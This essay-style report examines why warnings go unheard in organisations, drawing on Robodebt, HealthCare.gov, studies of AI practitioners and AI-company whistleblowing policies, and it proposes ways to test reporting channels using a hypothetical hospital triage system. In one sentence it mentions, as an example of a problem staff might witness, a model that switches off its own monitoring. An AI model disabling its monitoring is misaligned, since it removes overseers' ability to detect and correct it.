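Keil's auditors also described managers ignoring warnings, which Keil called the "deaf effect". One auditor wrote many reports and escalated them as far as possible. The managers thanked the auditor over lunch and ended the engagement. The launch of HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, may have involved both effects. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, consultants warned of many of the site's problems in March 2013, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about the findings in April. Lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that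 the project was on track, but the site failed publicly in October.

In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 students to play a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems and must choose between launching the system and delaying it for more tests. Students took the report more seriously if the person who wrote it was credible and had the job of reporting such problems, and those who took it seriously were more willing to delay. Real managers may be harder to persuade because, unlike the students, they have budgets and reputations to protect. In a later dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar (2009) found that an illusion of control and a highly political workplace made people more likely to ignore bad news.

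A nurse who thinks the rankings are wrong therefore starts at a disadvantage compared with Rao, whose job is to measure accuracy. The group can reduce this disadvantage by adding a duty to report odd rankings to every nurse's job description, and by having Fiona Garrity forward important concerns under both her own name and the nurse's.

People who report bad news can also change how they present it. An auditor who helped to stop a dangerous project told Keil that the auditors had presented themselves as part of the company's team rather than as the police. They also offered to take the blame with the project manager's boss. This approach probably works better with a manager who is struggling than with one who is hiding something.

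### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. People who could not disprove the result often received a demand for repayment.

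Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half while truthfully reporting no income. The system would spread the earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and count A$13,000 as undeclared income. Anyone who handles welfare claims could see the error, because benefits depend on what people earn in each fortnight.

Some front-line staff saw the problem with Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer. In early 2017 she had written to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, explaining how the process was producing debts that people did not owe. Officials responded, but the department went on averaging incomes until November 2019.

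Warnings came from lawyers as well as the front line. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised that averaging did not fit the law. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft, but the department never had the draft finalised.

The Commission called the scheme crude and cruel, and neither fair nor legal. It found that Campbell had done nothing of substance after receiving information indicating that averaging was illegal. In 2021 the Federal Court put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at more than A$1.7 billion.

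The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so an official who accepted the objection would have had to tell ministers that the money did not exist. An anonymous channel would not have changed that. Fear doesn't explain this failure very well, since Taylor wrote to the head of the department by name, and neither does a lack of credibility, since advising on the law was the lawyers' job.

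Two simpler measures might have helped. One was to require a signed answer, by a fixed date, to the question "Is averaging lawful, and who says so?" The other was to let compliance officers stop any individual debt they could see was wrong. Staff objections to a large programme are often mistaken, but this one concerned a legal question that the departments could have settled in a few weeks.

### Studies of people who build AI

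People who build AI describe both fear and a sense of futility. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed practitioners. It found that practitioners still face limited training, uneven support from their organisations and a lack of methods that fit their daily work.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns of their own choosing. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Company incentives and insecure personal circumstances limited what people could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Many engineers already recognise ethical problems but lack the authority to act on them, so training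 them to recognise such problems is not enough.

Ethics staff can find it just as hard to speak up. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their work competed with launch dates and was hard to express in the metrics their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Because formal procedures gave them little support, they took a personal risk whenever they raised an issue, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Unlike Garrity in the hospital example, they had no right to suspend anything.

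Repeated dismissal also wears people down. Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) felt exhausted and discouraged when others kept postponing their concerns about fairness or calling them impractical. The few people who still speak up may then stop or leave.

Many staff stay silent simply because they see nothing to report. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation where most project staff ignored the responsible AI templates, workflows and training that the governance team had produced. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. Staff seemed to associate responsible AI with gender and race, so they dismissed privacy and safety risks in projects that involved neither.

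Protection from retaliation won't help people who see no problem. They need examples from their own work and questions that are hard to answer with a plain "no", such as "Which patients would this model harm first if it were wrong?"

Most of these studies rely on interviews, so they explain how concerns get lost but not how often. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to researchers.

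### What the 90% figure shows

AIWI warns AI company staff that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under American federal law. The number comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, who are lawyers and staff at a firm that represents whistleblowers. They collected 102 published decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two financial laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act. In 91% of the cases the employee had reported only inside the company, in 5% only to the government and in 4% to both. A decision-maker found illegal retaliation in 19 of the cases, and in 18 of those the employee had reported only internally.

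Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation. Their data can't show this, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people reported each way. The percentages correspond to about 93 internal cases and 5 external ones, a ratio of nearly 19 to one. If 19 people report internally for every one who goes only to the government, both groups face about the same risk. If five do, internal reporters are almost four times as likely to end up in such a case, and if 40 do, about half as likely. Nobody seems to know the true ratio, but most people probably tell a manager first.

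The cases are also unrepresentative, because they leave out people who settled, gave up or never sued, and they concern financial wrongdoing rather than dangerous models. Modesitt, in *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, found very little data on whistleblower cases of any kind. The Tech Worker Handbook cites a study in which 69% of whistleblowers reported losing their jobs or having to retire. That figure is alarming, but it is weak evidence of the risk to a nurse who mentions a bad ranking to the shift leader.

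The figure does support the narrower conclusion that some people suffer for reporting inside their own company. Kohn and colleagues suggest that anonymity has helped protect people who report to the government. This seems right, since an employer can't punish somebody it can't identify.

AIWI notes that OpenAI checks on people 30 to 45 days after a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment closes. This is a good idea, but retaliation may not show up until an annual appraisal or the next round of redundancies, so a second check after a year would catch more of it.

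### How good the evidence is for each remedy

Of the common remedies, managers' openness has the best evidence, though its measured effect is small. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and other crew at an American restaurant chain, and separately followed 223 shift managers for ten months. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, reports that staff spoke up more if they saw their manager as open to ideas, largely because they felt safer. The leadership behaviours in the study explained an additional 6% of the variation in speaking up among the crew, and 2% among the shift managers after allowing for how much each had spoken up before.

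If openness alone accounted for that 2%, roughly 57% of staff with more open managers would speak up more than average, compared with 43% of the rest. Detert and Burris suspect that the effect is larger in jobs that are harder to leave, since an unhappy cook can find another job nearby. Better performers responded most, which is unfortunate because weaker performers also notice faults.

NYU Stern summarises three later studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers. People who felt powerless withheld more, but the effect was much weaker if they saw their supervisor as open to input.

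These studies measured openness in general, so the case for asking specific questions is partly an inference. People can easily answer "no" to "Any concerns?", whereas "Which ranking last night did you trust least?" prompts them to name one. Executives should ask such questions too, not only shift leaders. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño) found that when people felt it was risky or futile to speak up, they blamed leaders two to five levels above them almost as often as their immediate boss. Palmer, the chief operating officer, therefore affects what nurses say even if they have never met.

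Even leaders who get on well with their employees need to ask them about concerns. Contrary to their expectations, MacMillan et al. (2020) found that employees who got on well with their leader sent fewer warnings about threats.

Visible action on earlier concerns is the obvious remedy for the belief that speaking up is futile. The evidence is fairly consistent but indirect, because it comes from interviews and surveys of what people believe rather than from organisations that started acting on concerns and measured the results. Morrison and Milliken argue that people generalise from a few cases, so seeing managers ignore one or two suggestions may convince them that managers ignore everything. Seeing managers act on a few concerns could have the opposite effect. If Denise Wray, the head of internal audit, finds Nowak's order and Palmer withdraws it, a notice about this in all three hospitals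 would probably persuade more nurses to speak up than another poster about the website.

There is less evidence for closing the loop, which means telling the person who raised a concern what was decided and why. Its benefit is hard to separate from the benefit of acting on the concern, and even a polite refusal may discourage some people. But it takes a few minutes, and without it, raising a concern can seem futile even when it led to a fix. If Steve Hollis, the engineer, corrects the fault with missing blood pressure readings and tells nobody, the nurse who reported it will see the same screen as before and assume that nothing happened.

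Aviation has the best-known example of largely blame-free reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA does not use them to punish people, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

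The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) found from cockpit voice recordings of accidents that the outcome of an emergency depends on whether anyone listens, as well as on whether someone speaks up.

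The hospital group could copy the separation fairly cheaply by having the patient safety office receive near-miss reports and remove names before heads of department see them. The office would also have to remove dates, because with six nurses on a shift, a date could help identify who made the report.

The evidence is weakest for rewarding early warnings. Morrison and Milliken recommend rewarding people who bring sensitive information, but offer no data on whether it works. The GAO reports that enforcement work using information from the public has returned billions of dollars to the US Treasury since 2019. Some of the agencies involved pay for such information, but the total doesn't show how much the payments added, and it concerns reports to regulators rather than to a shift leader. Paying nurses for each report would mostly increase the number of reports. It seems safer to thank people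 publicly, if they agree, and to count good warnings in their favour at appraisals, including those that turn out to be false alarms.

According to a CBS News article that draws on Detert's research, suggestion boxes, ombudsmen and open-door policies can reinforce the idea that honesty is dangerous, because they imply a need for secrecy. This is a fair criticism of an organisation that relies on them, but a poor reason to close the anonymous website, which a nurse will still need if the problem is Nowak.

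### Whether easy reporting brings trivial complaints

A shorter form probably does bring in more reports that reveal no fault, and sorting them takes time. Suppose a long form that requires evidence brings the patient safety office 40 reports a month, of which five reveal a real fault, while a two-line form brings 200, of which ten do. If each report takes ten minutes to read and sort, the office spends about 27 more hours a month on the short form and finds five more faults, or a little over five hours for each. That time is well spent if the faults resemble the missing blood pressure readings, but not if they are mostly spelling mistakes on the screen.

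The calculation assumes that readers are as attentive to the 200th report as to the first. If 95% of reports are trivial, readers will start to skim, and easy reporting can itself cause a deaf effect. The group can reduce this risk by having two people take turns reading and by grouping reports of the same fault. A nurse should be able to write down a doubt in 30 seconds, but waking Palmer should still require a trigger.

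Self-serving complaints are harder to deal with. A nurse who wants Nowak's job has a reason to report the order, and an engineer may call a rival's model unsafe to get more computing time. But the nurse's ambition doesn't change whether the order was given, and Wray can check the records without judging the nurse's character. Motive matters more when the only evidence is the reporter's word. Wray should then look for a second source before acting against anyone, but still take any simple precaution that protects patients in the meantime.

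If Morrison and Milliken are right, managers who worry a lot about selfish complaints cause some of the silence. The group could test whether that worry is justified before tightening the rules. Garrity could take 50 recent reports, remove the names and ask a nurse and a manager to mark separately which ones wasted the office's time. If they disagree about many of them, the manager may be dismissing as trivial some reports that a nurse would want somebody to read.

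## Testing whether concerns get through

If the hospital group receives no reports about its triage system next quarter, either the system has worked well or the nurses have given up reporting. The group can't tell which from the number of reports, so it needs other tests. These take anywhere from an hour to several weeks.

Measure 8.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers a rough standard for the results in its examples of a healthy risk culture. One example is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns about the most serious risks, know the channels for doing so, and are familiar with the company's safety framework. Another is that staff actively use the internal channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. A third is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information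 about these risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

A company need not show every sign on the list, but survey results and channel use are most informative when read together. Staff may feel comfortable with a channel they have never tried, and a busy channel may be full of reports that nobody answers.

### Ask ten operators whom they would tell

Peter Ames, who chairs the quality committee, could ask each of ten nurses on a night shift, "The system has just given a 5 to a man with chest pain. Who do you tell?" and then, "What if the shift leader says to forget it?" The ten should include agency nurses and somebody who started last month.

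The result is bad if three of them name a manager who left in March, or if most can answer the first question but not the second. It is also bad if all ten name the same experienced nurse, who has no role on the group's map, because the real reporting line then differs from the written one and will stop working when that nurse retires.

Ten correct answers don't show that all staff know whom to tell. If a quarter of staff didn't know, ten people chosen at random would all answer correctly about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If a tenth didn't know, this would happen about 35% of the time. The test will usually find widespread ignorance but can easily miss a problem that affects fewer staff. Nurses may also know whom to tell and still not do it, especially if the person asking is their boss.

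AI companies could learn something from even this simple test. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with and a survey of current and former staff at the leading developers. Many did not know or understand their company's internal system, and one said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". According to a former insider, managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. People who agree to talk to AIWI may be unusually worried, but a company that asks all its staff whether they understand the system spares them from having to raise the subject themselves.

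### Send a test report

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 American companies by sending each four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond promptly.

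*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Soltes drew the companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed firms and gave each two weeks to answer. One firm replied to the bribery question after three weeks, explaining that "something happened with the mailbox". Soltes had also planned to test phone lines, but call-takers' written accounts of the same story varied too much. At one firm the line went dead after 11 minutes on the first call and 13 on the second, both times while the call-taker was looking for the number Soltes would need to follow up the report. Smaller firms, which often have no compliance department, may do worse.

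The hospital group could send a test report every quarter. Denise Wray, the head of internal audit, receives the real reports, so the chair of the audit committee should arrange the tests. One test should name Wray as the person who must not see the report, to check that the software keeps it from her. The group has promised a reply within two working days, so a reply after nine days is a bad result. It is also a bad result if whoever replies presses the nurse for a name.

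A test report should not accuse a real person or take a nurse away from patients. Lawyers at Soltes's university worried about misleading the companies, so Soltes asked about hypothetical situations, using words like "suppose". The hospital group can avoid most of this difficulty by announcing that it will send occasional tests, without saying when, and by disclosing each test as soon as a reply arrives.

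The main weakness of the test is that a hotline can work while the investigator who receives the reports does nothing. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, an American security systems company, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years concerned a single theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if ADT had investigated the first call properly. ADT would have done well on a test that measured only whether calls got through.

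### Trace past incidents

The group can find faults further along the reporting line by taking an incident and working out who knew what, and when. Suppose Wray reviews the case of the patient who collapsed in Dr Nowak's waiting room in August, whose record had no blood pressure reading. Nurses had first noticed in April that missing readings distorted the rankings.

| Date | Days since first notice | Who learned of the fault | What changed for patients |
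|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 0 | A nurse, the shift leader and Ruth Palmer, the chief operating officer | One hospital switched the system off for the night |
| 21 April | 1 | The supplier, which later promised a correction by 31 July | Nothing |
| 14 August | 116 | The patient safety office, after the collapse | Nurses began to rank patients themselves if the reading was missing |
| 8 October | 171 | The quality committee | Nothing further |

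The news reached the accountable executive within hours, but the committee learned of the fault only after a patient had been hurt, because Palmer expected the correction in July and left the matter out of the June report. Anyone who stopped tracing at the executive would have concluded that the reporting line worked perfectly. It also took 116 days for anybody to introduce a precaution that cost almost nothing. A trace should therefore record the time to the first protective step as well as the time to the executive and the board.

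Companies that have signed the EU code will need much of this material anyway. After a serious incident, they must report the chain of events that led to it, and later a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. The code asks companies to keep records beforehand because the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. Its list of records doesn't include the dates when managers and directors found out, so a company that wants to test its reporting line should add them.

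Hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In April, the missing readings were one fault among several. Tracing back from an incident also covers only problems that eventually became visible. To correct for both, Wray could pick ten entries at random from the nurses' logs and follow each one forward. If four of them end with a manager who can't remember receiving them, the reporting line has a gap, whether or not anyone was harmed.

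### Survey staff anonymously

Unlike these tests, an anonymous survey can reveal that a nurse saw a problem and told nobody, if it asks what people did as well as how they feel. It is harder to give a merely polite answer to "Did you see a problem with the rankings this year?", "Whom did you tell?" and "What happened next?" than to "Do you feel able to speak up?"

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". But an overall figure can hide fear within one team. Suppose that 60 of a company's 1,500 people test its models, and only 12 of them agree, while 90% of everyone else does. The company scores 87%, well above the benchmark, although 48 of its 60 testers did not agree. Companies should therefore report results by team, except for teams so small that a manager could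 guess who gave which answer.

The people who are most afraid may not answer the survey. If 60% of staff respond and 80% of those feel safe raising concerns, the company knows only that 48% of all staff feel safe. A low response rate is itself a bad result, particularly in a single department.

### Nine reports from 1,500 people

Suppose a firm of 1,500 people logs nine reports of AI safety problems in a year, or 0.6 per 100 staff. Directors read in their board paper that the firm answered all nine within a month and received no complaints of retaliation. They could reasonably conclude that the AI works well and that the few people with concerns got prompt answers.

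Then the firm runs an anonymous survey, and everybody answers it.

| | People | Share of those who saw a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Saw an AI safety problem | 180 (12% of staff) | 100% |
| Told someone | 72 | 40% |
| Told nobody | 108 | 60% |
| Made a report that the firm logged | 9 at most | 5% |

For every logged report, 12 people saw a problem and told nobody. Another 63 or more told someone, but no report reached the log. The firm should probably start with the second group, since whatever keeps the first group quiet didn't stop them. If most of them told their line manager, the firm can ask those managers what they did next. Some will have fixed the problem on the spot, and others will have forgotten it.

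The next step is to find out what people saw. If each problem had nine witnesses on average, the 180 people saw only 20 different problems, and the nine reports might cover almost half of them. "AI safety problem" could also mean anything from a rude chatbot to a model that switches off its own monitoring. A box for a one-sentence description would show what kind of problem each person saw.

The firm should also ask the 108 why they said nothing. The answer options should include fear, doubt that speaking up would help, "I fixed it myself" and "I thought somebody else had reported it". If 80 of them fixed the problem themselves, the firm needs better records of near misses more than it needs another protected channel.

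The figures are less certain if some people don't answer. Suppose only 900 do, with the same percentages, and none of the other 600 saw a problem. Then 108 people saw a problem and about 65 of them told nobody, which is still seven times the number of reports.

An outside benchmark would not have settled the matter. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells reporting systems, covers 4,052 organisations. Their median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, and the middle half ranged from 0.71 to 4.36. The firm's rate of 0.6 looks low by comparison, but NAVEX counts every kind of report, including harassment and expenses, while the firm's nine concern only AI. Rates also vary with the counting method. Organisations that log concerns from every source, including conversations and emails, had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06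 for those that count only web and hotline reports. NAVEX also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports of any kind.

If the firm fixes its channels, its report count will rise and look worse. If 180 people again see a problem next year, but 60% of them tell someone and half of those concerns reach the log, the firm will log 54 reports instead of nine, with no more faults than before. Somebody should tell the board to expect this. According to NAVEX's *Research*, many executive teams have said their "goal" is zero reports, but a company can easily reach zero by not telling staff that the channel exists.

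### Do more reports mean fewer lawsuits?

The largest study of this question also suggests that heavy use of a reporting channel is a good sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that the reports came from NAVEX's system and dated from 2004 to 2017.

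*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' earlier summary covering over 900 companies, compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation. If use followed a bell curve, that would be the distance from an average company to one in roughly the top sixth. Companies that used it more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

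Stubben and Welch think reports help managers deal with problems before they reach a court. They point out that if the number of reports simply reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. They also found no evidence that more employees at those companies reported to regulators. Both points count against the idea that many reports are a sign of a bad company.

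But they don't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used theirs less. A well-run company may encourage reports and treat people well enough that few of them sue. If so, increasing the number of reports at a badly run company would do little. Cause could also run the other way, if companies that expect to be sued discourage staff from putting complaints in writing.

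An experiment would be more convincing. A company with 40 sites could promote its channel at 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups a year later. The hospital group has only three hospitals, which is too few for this. Lawsuits would also be a poor measure of whether nurses are reporting bad rankings.

### Commission an audit

An auditor can repeat all these tests and also open records that nobody else may see. In the hospital group, Wray could take 20 concerns from the logs and check how many appear in the quality committee's papers, whether the wording became milder on the way, and whether anyone with a stake in the answer handled them. The result would be bad if a third of the serious concerns never reached the committee, or if managers had closed several as "no action" without giving a reason.

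In work on the three lines model, Jonas Schuett argues that an internal audit team that reports to the board can help directors oversee management. The reporting line is important because if Wray reported to Palmer, Palmer would be the first to read the finding that the June report didn't mention the missing blood pressure readings, and could ask Wray to soften it. Because Wray reports to the audit committee, Palmer can dispute the finding but can't remove it.

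An audit team costs money and takes up people's time. For a company that builds advanced AI, though, it costs little compared with training a model, and the board has few other ways to check what managers tell it.

Audits can mislead because checking that a document exists is easier than checking that it works. Soltes notes that testing whether a hotline works falls outside auditors' traditional job of assessing a company's controls. Audit instructions should therefore require a test report, interviews with night staff and at least one unannounced visit.

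The group needs an outside auditor for the protected channel, since Wray runs it and can't audit her own work. Outsiders have seen other organisations' channels and don't depend on the group for promotion, but they know less about emergency medicine and may hope the group will hire them again. The audit committee should choose and pay them, and receive their draft at the same time as management does.

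### What outsiders can see of AI companies

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on an AI company. The Future of Life Institute relies instead on public documents and company survey answers for the three whistleblowing indicators in its July 2026 index.

One indicator measures whether a company has published none, some or all of its whistleblowing policy. The most open companies would also publish outcomes, such as the number and subjects of reports and how satisfied the whistleblowers were. Another indicator measures the quality of the policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI score between 5 and 6 out of 10, Meta scores 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba and Mistral get 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai get 0. The institute gives 0 wherever it finds no information, so a low score may mean a bad system or an undisclosed one.

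All nine companies score 0 both for measuring whether their system works and for having an independent body certify it. They may do some of this privately, but outsiders can't tell. The quality scores therefore reflect what the companies promise rather than results. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked how independent each company's whistleblowing function was. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the answer that it can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval.

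The remaining indicator, on reporting culture and track record, assesses what companies have done, based on known cases of retaliation, non-disparagement agreements, leaks and departures over safety. This is closer to what an employee wants to know, but it depends on what becomes public. The index lists two employment tribunal claims against Google, one of which a judge dismissed in full. It lists no cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Their staff may have had nothing to report, or may have had no safe way to report it, as with the nurses in a quarter with no reports.

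AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign uses a simpler scale. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who is protected, who investigates and by when. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as numbers of reports, retaliation complaints, appeal rates and staff trust. AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. Its table of six companies puts only OpenAI at Level 1 and none at Level 2, but Anthropic has published its policy since the table was made. In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, Anthropic had no public policy but said it expected to share more, so companies can move up the scale within months.

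### Should companies publish outcome figures?

The strongest reason to publish these figures is their effect on the company's own staff. An engineer who reads that the company received 40 reports, acted on 18 and answered all of them within 60 days has some reason to think that raising a concern is worthwhile. Job applicants could compare companies, and regulators could see which ones seem never to receive reports of problems. Companies in other industries already publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, and the Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish theirs every year. AIWI also argues that any company that takes its whistleblowing system seriously should already have the figures.

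The main argument against publishing the number of reports is that people will misread it. If the firm of 1,500 published only its totals, nine one year and 54 the next, journalists might write that safety problems had risen sixfold. Its managers would then have a reason to keep the number down, and the easiest way to do that is to make reporting harder. AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good, but a footnote saying so won't prevent misleading headlines.

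Reporting small numbers can also identify the people who complained. If a company reports one retaliation complaint from a 15-person safety team, colleagues will probably work out who made it. AIWI is right that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, but a detailed case summary could reveal a weakness in a model before the company has fixed it.

These are good reasons to choose the figures carefully, but not to withhold all of them. A company could leave out any breakdown with fewer than ten people in it, delay publishing details of faults it hasn't fixed, and always print the number of reports beside the survey result. The firm of 1,500 would then publish "9 reports; 180 staff saw a problem; 108 told nobody" in the first year and "54 reports; 180 staff saw a problem; 72 told nobody" in the next. A journalist could still write about the sixfold rise in reports, but would have to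 omit the survey figures printed beside it.
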